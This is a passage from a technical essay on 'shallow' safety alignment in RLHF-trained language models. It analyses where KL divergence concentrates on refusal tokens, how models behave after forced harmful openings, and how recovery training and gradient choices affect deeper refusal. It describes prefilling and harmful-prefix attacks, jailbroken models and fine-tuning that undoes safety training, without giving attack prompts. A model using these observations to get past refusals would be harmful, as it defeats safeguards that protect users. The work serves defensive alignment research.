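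A policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can always do something that the reference model does only once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often, and conclude that the base model gives too much probability to simple behavior that isn't humanlike.

The experiment is also limited evidence for premise 4, because reinforcement learning found a switch that used little divergence and left the rest of the output to the base model. The evidence comes from three runs with 20 nats and three with 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned to earn much less reward. They also say that the experiment does not directly confirm the theorem, because the base model and the training were too weak. The teacher earned a reward for every student reply, so switching earlier earned it more rewards. A safety reward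 that scores the whole response once does not give this bonus.

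## Why divergence falls on deciding tokens, early or late

The lower bound gives the minimum divergence needed for a given refusal rate, but not where in the response that divergence falls. Premise 2 is that a few early tokens decide whether the response is a refusal, and therefore most of the safety reward. The RLHF objective makes the optimal model concentrate its divergence on these tokens because they decide the reward, and would do so even if they came late in the response.

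### The optimal model, one token at a time

The optimal model reweights the reference model's complete responses by exponentiated reward. A language model has to carry out that reweighting one token at a time, before the rest of the response exists, so it needs a measure of how much reward each prefix can still lead to. For a prefix s, that measure is the soft value:

V(s) = β ln E[ exp( r(x, y) / β ) ],

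where the average runs over the complete responses y that the reference model would write from s. Once a response is finished, the soft value is its reward. For the prompt alone, the soft value is the best achievable score on the whole objective, which was 0.50 in the earlier example.

The probability that the optimal model writes a given prefix is the total probability of all the responses that begin with it. Adding these up gives

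π*(s) = π_ref(s) · exp( V(s) / β ) / Z(x).

Now take the same expression for s followed by one more token a, and divide it by the expression for s:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( [ V(s, a) − V(s) ] / β ).

A token that raises the soft value becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, and a token that lowers it becomes less likely. If no choice of next token changes the soft value, every factor is e⁰ = 1 and the optimal model gives each next token the same probability as the reference model does.

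Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive this formula differently. They treat each token as an action that may earn its own reward, and solve the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each prefix to that reward and the value one token later. When only the final token earns a reward, as in standard RLHF, their result reduces to the formula above. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write the soft value as a log-average under the reference model, as here, and base a training algorithm on it. Korbak and colleagues work only with whole sequences and interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for an agent's whole trajectory and notes that research on control as inference already contained it.

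The Bayesian reading also applies to single tokens. If the reward depends only on refusing, then as beta approaches zero, the optimal model always refuses and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. Each token's new probability is its reference probability times the reference model's chance of refusing after that token, divided by the reference model's chance of refusing before it.

The formula also gives the divergence at each prefix. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities and average over the optimal model's choices:

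KL at s = ( E[ V(s, a) ] − V(s) ) / β.

The per-token KL of the optimal model is the average rise in soft value at that token, divided by beta. This formula does not depend on the token's position.

### Soft value and average reward

The soft value of a prefix is close to the average reward the reference model would earn from that prefix when beta is large, but the two differ greatly at the betas that produce reliable refusal. The table uses a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 otherwise, with beta at 0.109, the value that raised refusals from 1% to 99%.

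| Reference model's chance of refusing from here | Soft value |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

If the reference model refuses 1% of the time after a given prefix, that prefix has an average reward of 0.01 but a soft value of 0.50. The soft value is higher because the optimal model can still make refusal nearly certain later. It equals the reward the optimal model would then receive minus the penalty for diverging. A token that raises the reference model's chance of refusal from 0.1% to 1% adds 0.24 to the soft value, three times as much as one that raises it from 50% to 100%. So a compliant opening loses little if a refusal remains reasonably possible afterwards.

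Soft value also explains why the timing of the reward doesn't affect the optimal model. Rafailov and colleagues use a known result that adding to each token's reward the change in some function of the prefix leaves the optimal model the same. A developer could reward a refusal as soon as it begins or when the response ends, and the optimal model would be the same as long as each complete response gets the same total reward.

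They also give a small example of deciding tokens in the middle of a text. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and falsified two details. The offer of 38k became 250k, and the entry-level position became a management position. For each token, they computed beta times the log-ratio between the trained and reference models. The values stood out at the falsified words and stayed much the same elsewhere, although the training data had compared only whole summaries. This is a single hand-made example, which they describe as qualitative, and it shows log-ratios on a fixed text rather than divergence over the model's own responses. But it fits the formula, because the log-ratios change where the quality of the summary changes.

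### How predicted harm moves during a response

The formula describes the model at the end of training. Young studies the gradient that pushes the model there, and begins by defining predicted harm. Each complete response has a harm score between 0 and 1. The predicted harm after t tokens, h_t, is the average score of the responses that the model in training would write from those tokens.

Suppose a model opens with "Sorry" 20% of the time. After "Sorry" its responses are always harmless, and after any other opening they are harmful 80% of the time. The predicted probability of harm starts at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The first token moves it to 0 or 0.8, and the average of these, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.64. In general, each token can move the prediction, but the average move is zero because the prediction already includes any expected move. A sequence of predictions with this property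 is called a martingale.

The harm information at a position is the average squared move there. In the example it is

0.2 × (0 − 0.64)² + 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.64)² = 0.102.

Moves at different positions are uncorrelated, so harm information summed over the response equals the total variance of harm. Here that variance is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230, of which the first token resolves 44% and later tokens the rest.

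To get the gradient, Young begins with the standard result for reinforcement learning, in which the gradient of expected harm is the average of the harm score times the gradient of the response's log-probability. The harm score is its starting prediction plus the moves at every position, and the log-probability is a sum over positions too. Multiplying the sums pairs every move with every token. If the move came before the token, it is already fixed when the model chooses the token, and the gradient of the token's log-probability averages to zero. If the move comes later, it averages to zero itself. Only the pairs at the same position remain, so the gradient at position t is

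E[ Cov( h_t , ∇ ln π(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ],

with the covariance taken over the next token and the average over prefixes. Both come from the model in training.

In the example, let the parameter be the log-odds of opening with "Sorry". The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.128, so raising the log-odds by 0.1 lowers expected harm by about 0.013. After "Sorry", the model may choose between "I can't" and "I won't", but predicted harm is zero either way, so the covariance is zero and changing that choice doesn't change expected harm. The zero-gradient theorem generalizes this result to every position past the harm horizon, the point at which the opening has determined the harm score. Those positions contribute nothing to the gradient of expected harm.

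Few real responses have such a sharp horizon. In the forced-opening experiment, the base Llama-2-7B model's harm rates correspond to a variance of 0.215 with no forced opening, 0.137 after "I cannot" and 0.021 after "I apologize, but I cannot". These figures pool 330 requests, so some of the variance may come from differences between requests, and the figures are only upper bounds on the variance left for later tokens to resolve within a single request. For gradual cases, Young uses an inequality in which the squared size of the gradient at a position is at most that position's harm information times a bound on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the next-token probabilities. A position with little harm information therefore has a small gradient.

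Young minimizes the sum of sequence KL and λ times expected harm. This is the RLHF objective divided by β, with harm as negative reward and λ = 1/β. For small λ, the average per-token KL at position t is of order λ² times the harm information there. The token-level formula gives the same result when β is large. If the model's next-token distributions can take any form, the formula also gives the constant, so the KL is about λ²/2 times the harm information, computed for the reference model.

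### How far the result reaches

A small λ means the reward pushes the model only weakly, and effective safety training needs a larger λ. For example, suppose a reference model refuses 1% of the time, a single token decides whether it refuses, and harm is 0 for refusing and 1 otherwise. The harm information at that token is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. At λ = 0.1, the approximation gives a KL of 0.00005 nats, which is about right, but the refusal rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%. Reaching 99% requires λ = 9.19, where the approximation gives 0.42 nats and the true KL is 4.50 nats.

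Under strong pressure, it also matters which model's harm information we use. A model that always refuses has no variance in harm, so it has no harm information at any position, even though it may be 4.61 nats from its reference model. Only the reference model's harm information can indicate where the divergence will go, and under strong pressure it is a rough guide to how much will go there.

In the case that matters most for shallow alignment, the opening settles the reward for every continuation the reference model could write. Later tokens then cannot change the soft value, so the exact optimum copies the reference model on those tokens at any beta, not only under weak pressure. The token-level formula therefore gives the strong version of Young's conclusion without the approximation.

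The analysis also assumes that each position has its own parameters, whereas a transformer shares its weights across positions. Young accounts for shared weights in an appendix and finds that the KL at a position can be above zero even where harm information is zero. Young calls this change incidental and proves that it is uncorrelated with predicted harm past the horizon. The appendix also includes a prediction that aligned models will differ from their base models at late positions without being any more likely to switch to a refusal there.

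As a toy example, suppose one parameter controls both the log-odds of refusing at token 1 and the log-odds of a formal phrase at token 20, and every response reaches token 20. Taking refusals from 1% to 99% moves both log-odds by 9.19. If the formal phrase started at 50%, it becomes almost certain, and token 20 adds 0.69 nats to the 4.50 at token 1. This extra divergence adds no reward, so the penalty favors a network that can adjust the two choices separately. Whether a real network does so depends on its architecture and how long it trains.

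This analysis also assumes that a fixed harm function is the only source of reward. Young acknowledges that a real reward model learns from limited preference data, and that its errors can create gradients where true harm would give none. Ordinary rewards for quality can also create such gradients. Suppose a refusal gets 0.1 more reward if it ends by suggesting a safe alternative, which the reference model does in 20% of its refusals. At a beta of 0.109, the optimal model does so in 39% of them, which adds 0.09 nats of divergence per refusal. That is much less than the 4.50 nats for refusing, but it falls near the end of the response, where the suggestion appears.

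The zero gradient comes from the reward term, so it would remain even if beta were zero. But the gradient is zero only on average over many responses. An update computed from a handful of samples can push late tokens in some direction by chance, and the penalty then pulls them back toward the reference model.

### A reference model with two chances to refuse

Young's conclusion that shallow alignment is optimal requires a short harm horizon. A simple example shows what the objective favors without one. A reference model has two opportunities to refuse a harmful request. At token 1 it refuses with probability 0.01. If it doesn't, it continues to token 50, where it again refuses with probability 0.01. Otherwise it complies. A refusal at either point earns the full reward, and once the model starts refusing, it always continues to refuse. Premises 1 and 3 hold exactly.

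The trained model must always refuse. Let q be its probability of refusing at token 1. It then has to refuse at token 50 in all the remaining responses, which takes ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats each time, so the total divergence is

q ln( q / 0.01 ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q) / 0.99 ) + (1 − q) · 4.61.

The minimum is at q = 0.5025.

| How the trained model refuses | KL at token 1 | KL at token 50 | Total (nats) |
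|---|---|---|---|
| Always at token 1 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| As the reference model does at token 1, otherwise at token 50 | 0 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| At token 1 half the time, otherwise at token 50 | 1.63 | 2.29 | 3.92 |

The lowest-divergence way to refuse every time puts more divergence at token 50 than at token 1. Refusing only at the opening, as a shallowly aligned model does, requires 0.69 nats more. Leaving token 1 unchanged and refusing at token 50 if the model hasn't already refused also requires slightly less divergence than always refusing at token 1, because the reference model's rare early refusals then add no divergence.

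The reference model refuses 1.99% of the time, so always refusing needs at least ln(1/0.0199) = 3.92 nats. A model meets that bound only if it keeps the reference model's refusals in their original proportions, and about half of them start at token 50. A model that always refuses at token 1 never produces those later refusals, so it needs more than 3.92 nats. More generally, when the reward treats all refusals alike, the share of refusals that start at each position is the same in the optimal model as in the reference model.

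Harm information correctly identifies the late token. For the reference model, it is 0.0097 at token 1 and 0.0098 at token 50. The example is consistent with Young's theorems because the first token does not determine the harm, so the horizon extends to token 50.

This example exposes a problem in one of the appendix formulas. Young gives the best next-token distribution within the horizon as the reference model's distribution reweighted by exp(−λ h_t), plus a term for an added recovery penalty, which is zero here. The formula uses predicted harm, h_t, where the exact optimum uses soft value. The paper defines predicted harm assuming the trained model writes the continuation. As λ grows, that model refuses at token 50 if it has not already refused, so predicted harm approaches zero whether it continues or refuses at token 1. The formula then leaves token 1 unchanged and puts all the divergence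 at token 50, for 4.56 nats. If the reference model wrote the continuation instead, predicted harm would be 0.99 after continuing and 0 after refusing, and a large λ would move every refusal to token 1, for 4.61 nats. Both exceed the 3.92-nat optimum because predicted harm, unlike soft value, leaves out the divergence that a later refusal will require. At small λ the difference disappears to leading order, so the equilibrium bound is unaffected.

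### What would make the deciding tokens early

In the two-fork example, the reference model continues a refusal once it has begun, as the premise requires, but it does not persist in the same way with compliance. If the reference model almost never refuses after a compliant opening, the opening determines the outcome in both directions, and the optimal model has to diverge from the reference model there.

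The argument does predict early divergence if we add the premise that the chance of refusal at token 50 is 0.01% instead of 1%. About 99% of refusals then begin at token 1, in both the reference model and the optimal model. Refusing every time requires 4.60 nats of divergence, of which 4.51 fall at token 1 and 0.09 at token 50.

Lyu and colleagues offer some support for it. They found that next-token probability rises after the opening in harmful answers too, which suggests that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. They point out that a probability around 0.5 for one exact token is high in ordinary prose, where many equivalent wordings share the remaining probability.

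That measurement cannot rule out late refusals that are rare at every token but add up over a long response. Suppose the reference model refuses with probability 0.01 at token 1, and then with probability 0.0001 at each of the next 299 tokens if it has not refused yet. A probability of 0.0001 would not show up in an average next-token probability of 0.5, but over 299 tokens it leads to refusals in 2.9% of all responses, almost three times the share that refuse at token 1. If every refusal earns the same reward, the optimal model that always refuses starts 74% of its refusals after token 1. Only 0.62 of its 3.24 nats of divergence fall on token 1.

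So the relevant quantity is the share of the reference model's refusals that begin late. We could estimate this share by sampling many responses to harmful requests and recording where each refusal starts, but not from next-token probabilities along fixed answers. The prompts that need the most divergence are those the model almost always answers, and they would require a great many samples.

Assuming that early and late refusals earn the same reward also favors late ones. By token 50, a compliant answer may already contain the harmful instructions, and a reward model that scores the whole response can penalize it for including them. A lower reward for late refusals would shift the optimal model's divergence toward the opening, even if the reference model often refused late.

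## Harmful continuations that the trained model rarely writes

Once a safety-trained model has begun a harmful answer, it tends to continue much as its pretrained version would. Refusing at that point would require further divergence from the pretrained model, but this would add very little to the sequence KL because the model rarely writes harmful openings. A KL budget therefore may not explain why the model continues.

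### What the per-token KL plot measures

The main evidence that models stay close to their pretrained versions at depth is a plot by Qi and colleagues. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. They then compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B along these answers. At position k, the plot shows

KL( π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_pretrained(· | x, y_<k) ),

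where y_<k is the first k − 1 tokens of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

The chat model comes first in this KL, as in the RLHF penalty, but neither of the two models wrote the prefixes. At the first position this makes no difference, because the prefix is the prompt alone. From the second position on, the plot follows text that the chat model would hardly ever write. Llama-2-7B-Chat's two stock refusals leave at most 3.9% of its answers for every other opening, harmless ones included. (Qi and colleagues sampled with settings that drop unlikely tokens, so the model's full distribution may give harmful openings somewhat more probability.)

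An example shows how far such a plot can depart from the budget. Suppose a pretrained model refuses a request at the first token 1% of the time. When it starts to comply instead, it switches to a refusal at one later token 0.1% of the time. Model A refuses at the first token 99% of the time and otherwise copies the pretrained model, which gives it a sequence KL of 4.50 nats. Model B also refuses at the first token 99% of the time, but when it starts to comply, it switches to a refusal at the later token 91% of the time.

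Along a harmful answer, model A has no divergence at the later token, while model B has 5.96 nats there, more than at the first token. A plot of these values would make model A look shallow and model B deep, which fairly describes their behavior. But model B's sequence KL is only 4.56 nats, because it reaches the later token in 1% of its responses. The two models therefore have almost the same sequence KL, and nearly all of it comes from the first token.

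The plot also leaves out the text that the chat model does write, such as a 325-token refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that Qi and colleagues quote. Any divergence along such refusals counts at nearly full weight in the sequence KL, but it cannot be measured on harmful answers.

The pretrained model may not have been the reference model for RLHF. If supervised fine-tuning came first, the KL penalty in RLHF did not apply to the divergence from fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning on written refusals raises the refusal rate from 1% to 90%, and RLHF then raises it to 99%. The final model is at least 4.50 nats from the pretrained model, but RLHF required a divergence of only 0.07 nats from the fine-tuned model, which was its reference.

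The plot is still good evidence of how chat models treat harmful text, but not of where a KL budget went.

### The cost of turning back

Take the pretrained model in the example as the reference model for RLHF, and suppose training has already produced model A. Raising its recovery rate from 0.1% to 91% takes

0.91 × ln(0.91 / 0.001) + 0.09 × ln(0.09 / 0.999) ≈ 5.96 nats

after each compliant opening (the unrounded rate is 90.7%). Only 1% of responses begin that way, so the sequence KL rises by 0.06 nats.

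Suppose a late refusal earns the full reward of 1 and beta is 0.109. By the log-odds rule, the optimal model adds 1/β = 9.19 to the log-odds of recovery, raising them from −6.91 to 2.28, which is a recovery rate of 91%. So the exact optimum recovers from most harmful openings, even though the KL penalty counts all the divergence this requires.

The rarity of the openings does not affect that optimum. Because they make up 1% of responses, the reward for recovery and the penalty both shrink by a factor of 100. Recovery adds 0.0091 to model A's expected reward and 0.0065 to its penalty. The net gain is tiny but positive, so the exact optimum includes recovery.

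The optimum also changes at the first token. The optimal model refuses immediately 99% of the time if late refusals get no reward, but only 90% of the time if they get the full reward, because a compliant opening then reduces the expected reward less. In the second case, the model starts to comply the other 10% of the time and later refuses in 91% of those cases. In total it refuses 99.1% of the time at a sequence KL of 4.42 nats, slightly more often than model A and with slightly less divergence.

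If late refusals earn full reward, a model that begins a harmful answer one time in ten and then refuses scores higher than model A on the penalized objective, even though few developers would want such a model. The objective similarly favored some late refusals in the two-fork example.

The KL penalty does become an obstacle to recovery if the reference model recovers rarely enough. At this beta, the optimal model recovers half the time when the reference model recovers from about one in 9,800 harmful openings. If the reference model recovers from one in a million, the optimal model recovers only 1% of the time.

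In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-9B-IT, a safety-trained model, continue from 500 tokens of harmful text and searched its next 50 tokens for a refusal. It refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time across four sets of harmful requests. If this model stays near its reference model that far into a response, as Qi and colleagues' plot suggests other models do, the 0.1% in the example is plausible. But these rates are averages, so some requests may have a much lower rate, and two of the four sets had no refusals.

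### When the reward is already lost

The calculation gave late refusals the same reward as immediate ones, but a reward model may score late refusals lower because of the harmful text before them. If that text loses the reward no matter what follows, diverging from the reference model after it can't raise the reward, as in Young's zero-gradient theorem. The optimal model then matches the reference model after that text at any beta.

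Intermediate rewards give intermediate results. The table uses the same reference model and the same beta of 0.109.

| Reward for a late refusal | Refuses at once | Turns back after a compliant opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| 0.75 | 98.0% | 49.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 9.0% |
| 0 | 99.0% | 0.1% |

A late refusal that earns half the reward is rare at the optimum. A developer who wants the model to refuse immediately near 99% of the time, and also to recover often when it does start a harmful response, would need something other than one score for the whole response.

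Forfeited reward explains some harmful openings better than others. Once an answer has given complete instructions, the harm is done, but if it has only agreed to help, a reward model should still score a refusal from that point higher than the full instructions. Yet Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42.1% of the time after just five tokens of a harmful answer. Five tokens seem unlikely to usually forfeit a response's whole reward.

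An opening can settle the harm score because the score ignores everything after it, or because the model almost never writes anything that would change the score. Young's harm horizon covers both cases without separating them, because it averages over the responses of the model in training. In the running example, turning back earns full reward, but model A turns back after only one in a thousand harmful openings. The harm information at the token where it could turn back is therefore only about 0.00001, although the exact optimum would turn back 91% of the time.

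### When the samples are missing

Such a small value matters because training follows gradients instead of jumping to the optimum. In the example, training can adjust the log-odds of refusing at once and the log-odds of turning back later. At the reference model, the objective rises about ten times as fast with the first (0.0099 per unit) as with the second (0.00099). By the time immediate refusals reach 99%, the second gradient has fallen a hundredfold, to 0.00001, so training does little to increase recovery even though recovery is still rewarded.

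Reinforcement learning also has to estimate these gradients from samples. At the start, about one response in 1,000 begins to comply and then refuses. For model A, the rate is one in 100,000, so a run could easily end without producing a single late refusal to reward. Qi and colleagues mention a connection to exploration, the problem of trying actions often enough to learn what reward they bring, and leave it for later work.

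The penalty is also weak on these prefixes because model A rarely writes them. If shared weights pushed model A 5 nats away from the reference model after harmful openings, its sequence KL would rise by 0.05 nats, and at this beta its score would fall by 0.005. Low divergence there is therefore more likely due to a lack of reward or samples than to the penalty, unless the reference model almost never turns back from a harmful opening.

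### Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning

Adding harmful prefixes to training without changing the reward would help distinguish between these explanations. Recovery should improve if only samples are missing, but not if the response has already lost the reward by the end of the prefix.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment. They trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and mathematics problems. For half of the prompts in the safety data, they started the chain of thought with flawed reasoning from another model, which was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The model being trained wrote the rest, and the reward depended only on its final answer.

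For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data without the flawed reasoning. The table gives the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe across 313 harmful requests, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Start of the reasoning | Before training | Ordinary RL | RL with flawed reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | its own | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Llama-8B | unsafe | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
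| Qwen-14B | its own | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen-14B | unsafe | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made both models almost completely safe when they wrote their own reasoning, but they were still unsafe about a fifth of the time when the reasoning started unsafely. Adding flawed reasoning to the training closed nearly all of that gap. Peng and colleagues' objective has no KL term in either case. It limits how far a single update can move the model but does not penalize distance from a reference model, so a KL budget cannot explain the difference.

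Their training method generates a group of responses to each prompt and discards the prompt if all of them earn a high reward. A request therefore drops out of training once the model reliably refuses it. Starting the responses with unsafe text can make their rewards differ again and bring the request back.

The content of the added reasoning also matters. In a separate test on Llama-8B, starting with safe reasoning gave worse results than adding none. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model could earn the reward just by following the safe text it was given. Adding unsafe reasoning to every harmful prompt worked less well than adding it to only some, because the model no longer learned to begin safely by itself.

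The experiment supports the missing-samples explanation for cases where the model can change course late and still earn the full reward. It does not settle the harder case, in which the harmful text is part of the answer. Ordinary training also raised safety after an unsafe start from 45.1% to 79.2% on Llama-8B, so a model can learn a good deal of recovery without those samples.

### Recovery examples in supervised training

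Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after its answer has begun with harmful text. They collected 256 harmful instructions, mostly from an existing set of adversarial prompts, and paired each with a refusal and a harmful response. The refusals came from Llama-2-7B-Chat and the harmful responses from a version of the same model whose safety training they had undone. Each training answer consisted of the first k tokens of the harmful response followed by the refusal. In half of the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest they drew k uniformly at random from 1 to 100.

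The resulting texts break off in the middle of a harmful sentence and start to refuse, so they provide samples that the usual methods lack. The training also gives the model an incentive to refuse after harmful text, because the loss rewards this directly and never scores the response as a whole.

The training data also included ordinary requests with the original model's own answers, at four times the weight, to preserve other behavior. Training on those answers penalizes KL divergence from the original model, but in the opposite direction to RLHF's penalty and only on harmless requests. Nothing directly penalized divergence on harmful requests, so the experiment does not show what a model would do under a sequence-level KL penalty.

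After this training, the per-token KL from the pretrained model was much higher at the later tokens of harmful answers. After 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful output 42% to 57% of the time, and the retrained model 3% to 5%. The higher KL alone would not establish this change in behavior, because shared weights could raise KL at those tokens without making refusals more likely.

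The retrained model was also more resistant to attacks that don't supply the opening of the response. Automatically optimized prompts succeeded on 18.4% of the HEx-PHI requests, down from 36.5%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still undid much of the safety training, but the harmful rate was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. Qi and colleagues call their implementation suboptimal because they could only add recovery examples to a finished chat model, not train one with them from the start.

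The effect weakens as the harmful text gets longer. Zhang and colleagues found that a Gemma-2-9B-IT model trained this way refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text, far more often than the unmodified model but not reliably. Qi and colleagues' training recipe stops at 100 tokens, so if the Gemma model was trained with that limit, much of what it learned carried over to longer harmful text than it had seen in training.

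Zhang and colleagues also found that chat models can refuse late without retraining. When they inserted the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer, most of the better-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time. Training had tied refusal to the start of a response. This is consistent with models lacking practice at refusing late, but it doesn't show why they lack it.

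### Young's recovery penalty

Young derives an objective that gives the model a reason to recover at every position. It adds a penalty to expected harm and sequence KL, so that training minimizes

λ · E_π[ harm ] + μ · E_Q[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · (1 − P(recovery token at t)) ] + KL( π ‖ π_base ).

Recovery tokens are words such as "Sorry" that suggest a turn toward refusal. Q is a fixed distribution of harmful prefixes, μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can weaken the penalty at later positions. Because the prefixes come from Q, the new term does not weaken when the trained model stops writing harmful openings.

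If the opening has already determined the harm score, the best model again follows the log-odds rule. In the main version of the result, the penalty adds μγ^(t−1) to the log-odds of a recovery token. With μ = 20 and γ = 0.99, a recovery token with a base probability of 0.1% rises to 62% at token 100 but only 1.5% at token 200. Setting γ to 1 removes this decline.

The required penalty grows when the base model almost never recovers. Raising the probability of recovery from one in a million to 50% takes a shift of 13.8 in the log-odds, which produces 6.2 nats of divergence after that prefix. Young warns that this may be impractical deep into harmful text, and that deeper alignment requires more total divergence and may sacrifice fluency or knowledge.

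The penalty in sequence KL, however, is much smaller than these figures suggest. Young's bound on the total averages the local penalties over prefixes from Q, whereas the objective averages them over prefixes from the trained model. A remark in Young's appendix accounts for this by multiplying the shift by the ratio of the prefix's probability under Q to its probability under the trained model. If Q contains a prefix 50 times as often as the trained model writes it, a shift of 13.8 needs a μγ^(t−1) of only 0.28. Rare openings are no longer an obstacle, because their rarity reduces the penalty for recovery without reducing the incentive.

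Under Young's assumptions, this incentive doesn't encourage harmful openings either. In the earlier example, full reward for late refusals encouraged them because a recovered response scored as well as an immediate refusal. Recovery doesn't change Young's harm score, so the model gains nothing by opening with compliance.

The assumption that the opening settles all the harm is awkward for the proposal, because recovering would then be pointless. Anyone who wants a model to recover presumably thinks that stopping prevents further harm, so correcting the harm score would be more natural. The penalty also applies to single tokens, not to the rest of the response, so a model could satisfy it by apologizing and then continue the harmful response. Young did not test the objective on a model.

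Any serious loss of capability would have to come through shared weights, because the added sequence KL on harmful requests is small. Qi and colleagues' recovery training gives some evidence of how large that loss is. Their model's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

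## What training code actually charges for

Premise 4 was that training finds the solution that needs the least divergence. Even a perfect optimizer would find that solution only if the code followed the gradient of sequence KL, and widely used training code often follows a different gradient.

### Two gradients

Write ρ_t for the log-ratio of the token at position t, which is ln[ π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]. Write ω_t for the gradient of ln π(y_t | x, y_<t), the change in parameters that makes this token more likely. Zhang and Ba put the two gradients side by side:

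sequence-level: E[ Σ_t ( Σ_{s≥t} ρ_s ) · ω_t ]

token-level: E[ Σ_t ρ_t · ω_t ]

Both averages run over the trained model's own responses. Reducing the KL makes tokens with a high weight less likely. A token's weight is its own log-ratio in the token-level gradient, and its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens in the sequence-level gradient. The log-ratios of earlier tokens drop out of both gradients, as earlier moves did in Young's gradient.

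The token-level gradient comes from code that adds up the per-token KLs along a sampled response and differentiates each one. The sum is a correct estimate of sequence KL, but its derivative is not the derivative of sequence KL. As Tang and Munos explain, sequence KL weights each per-token KL by the probability of reaching its prefix, and changing the parameters changes both. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled prefixes as fixed data, so it leaves out the change in how often each prefix occurs. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient and list TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training projects, among those the problem might affect.

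### Refusal tokens and compliance tokens

Suppose the reference model opens with R, which starts a refusal, 10% of the time, and otherwise with C, which starts a compliant answer. Partway through training, the trained model opens with R and C equally often. After R, it copies the reference model. After C, it always turns back to a refusal, which the reference model does only 5% of the time, so turning back adds ln(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats of KL divergence.

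| Opening | Own log-ratio | Later log-ratios, on average | Sequence-level weight | Token-level weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| C | −0.59 | 3.00 | 2.41 | −0.59 |

With the sequence-level gradient, C has the higher weight, so the penalty itself pushes the model toward refusing at once. With the token-level gradient, R has the higher weight, so the penalty pulls the model back toward compliant openings. Only the sequence-level gradient accounts for the fact that a refusal opening leads to text the reference model would write anyway, while a compliant opening leads to text the trained model has to change.

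This difference can determine whether the trained model refuses at the first token or after a compliant opening. In the earlier example, the reference model refuses at the first token 1% of the time and switches to refusing after 0.1% of compliant openings. Either kind of refusal earns a reward of 1, and beta is 0.109. The table shows where training converges when each gradient is combined with the reward.

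| Gradient of the penalty | Refuses at once | Turns back after a compliant opening | Refuses in total | Sequence KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | 90.2% | 90.7% | 99.1% | 4.42 |
| Token-level | 2.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% | 5.83 |

Once the model reliably turns back after a compliant opening, refusing at the first token earns only 0.09 more. The token-level gradient leaves out the 5.96 nats that turning back requires, so it barely changes the first token. The trained model ends up with more divergence, nearly all of it on late tokens, and fewer refusals.

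A real run might never get that far. With either gradient, the push toward refusing at once is initially ten times as strong as the push toward turning back, so the model would learn immediate refusals first and drift slowly toward late ones. If late refusals earn no reward, the model copies the reference model after either opening. The difference then disappears, and the early solution does not need a sequence-level penalty.

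Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about arithmetic in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. They divide a reasoning model's output into long attempts at an answer and short decisions to stop or try again. An attempt adds hundreds of log-ratios to the KL penalty and a decision adds one, so they conclude that the penalty constrains attempts more than decisions. This resembles the claim that a refusal adds little to the KL penalty because only a few tokens decide it. But the number of log-ratios matters only if the tokens diverge by similar amounts, since a long passage adds nothing if its token probabilities match the reference model's. Their penalty is also part of the reward, so their formula for the value of a decision includes the penalties on the text that follows it, which are large if the decision leads to heavily altered text.

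### In the reward or in the loss

The gradient a program follows depends largely on where it puts its KL estimate. If the estimate is part of the reward, the program treats it as a constant and makes the tokens of a response with a high estimate less likely. If it is part of the loss, the program differentiates the estimate.

Calling a KL penalty "per-token" can be misleading. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a paper on safety training, describes such a penalty, with the reward model's score arriving only at the final token. The penalty is part of the reward, and reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that come after it. The result is the sequence-level gradient, apart from approximations in how the algorithm estimates those later rewards.

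Shah and colleagues compared the two placements for two common KL estimates. One is the log-ratio. The other adds a correction, π_ref/π − 1, which averages zero and usually makes the estimate less noisy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with beta at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | reward | that of sequence KL | stable |
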